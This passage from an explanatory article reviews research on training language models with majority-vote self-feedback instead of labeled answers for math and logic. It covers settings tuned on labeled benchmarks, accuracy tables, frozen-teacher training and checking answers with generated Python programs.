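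Lin and colleagues also used labels to choose the method's settings. They varied the flip-rate threshold, the window length and the weight given to minority answers, and compared the results by accuracy and by the ratio of learned to degraded problems, both of which require correct answers. They recommended the settings that scored best on MATH-500, which was also one of the benchmarks used to evaluate the method. The method doesn't need labels while it runs, but they warn that settings that work on one data set may do worse on another, and that each data set may need its own tuning.

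The paper describes the method as robust to flip-rate thresholds between 0.2 and 0.4, but this is less informative than it seems. With a window of five votes, the flip rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, so every threshold from 0.2 up to just below 0.4 has the same effect.

### When the majority becomes more accurate

Majority-vote training doesn't always entrench the model's initial mistakes. Zuo and colleagues found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model's majority vote on AMC problems became more accurate during training. By the end, even its individual answers were, on average, over 20 percentage points more accurate than the original majority vote.

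Gkountouras and colleagues report a similar improvement with a different training method. They sample 32 solutions to each problem, find the majority answer and select one solution that reaches it. A frozen copy of the original model, given this solution, assigns probabilities to each word or word fragment in all 32 samples. The model in training learns to match these probabilities without being given the selected solution.

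With Qwen3-4B, this raised the accuracy of single answers on AMC problems from 66.0% to 76.5%. The accuracy of the majority vote also rose by 2.4 to 3.3 percentage points on four difficult benchmarks, but this amounts to only one more problem on each of two AIME tests, two more on AMC and about five more on GPQA. The number of AIME 2025 problems solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 14 to 19 out of 30, which is a stronger sign of learning.

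The effect depended on the original majority answer. Gkountouras and colleagues pooled 1,493 results from three models and grouped them by whether that answer was correct and whether it had at least half the votes.

| Majority before training | Number of results | Average change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct, less than half the votes | 239 | +21.5 |
| Correct, at least half the votes | 875 | +4.3 |
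| Wrong, less than half the votes | 338 | +2.6 |
| Wrong, at least half the votes | 41 | −3.0 |

Majority answers with at least half the votes were wrong in 41 of 916 cases, or 4.5%. Before training, a high share of the votes was therefore good evidence that these models' majority answer was correct. It would be weaker evidence afterward, because training raises the majority answer's share even when that answer is wrong.

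These results don't rule out the damage that Lin and colleagues found. Gkountouras and colleagues trained for a single pass through the problems, while Lin and colleagues trained for 30 to 60, and their teacher was a frozen copy of the model. When Gkountouras and colleagues let the teacher change along with the model, training collapsed within a few steps. Even with a frozen teacher, the majority vote didn't always improve. After the model trained on a separate pool of 339 problems, its single answers to AIME 2024 were more accurate, but its majority vote was less accurate.

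For comparison, Gkountouras and colleagues ran ordinary majority-vote training on the same pool. Accuracy on AIME 2024 reached 41.4% and then fell to 39.4% by the end of training. They point out that choosing the better checkpoint would have required labeled problems.

### Checking answers with a tool

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) warn in their survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, that feedback becomes more vulnerable to correlated errors as it relies less on independent evidence. For mathematics and logic, a computer can supply some of that evidence. Liao and colleagues had a second language model turn each sampled solution into a short Python program, run it and compare the result with the solution's answer. In their best setting, an answer that matched the program's result counted as five votes.

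With the check, the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached 20.8% accuracy on AIME 2024, compared with 15.8% after ordinary majority-vote training. The check changed the majority answer on only 5.4% of the problems, so many false majorities probably remained. The benefit was much larger on logic puzzles, where Liao and colleagues used a program that tests whether a set of logical statements is consistent. Ordinary majority-vote training lowered accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while training with the check raised it to 78.5%.

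A tool provides an independent check only if its instructions don't just repeat the answer being checked. When Liao and colleagues used a checking model with only half a billion parameters, the results were worse than with no check. The model often wrote a program that printed the solution's answer instead of calculating it.
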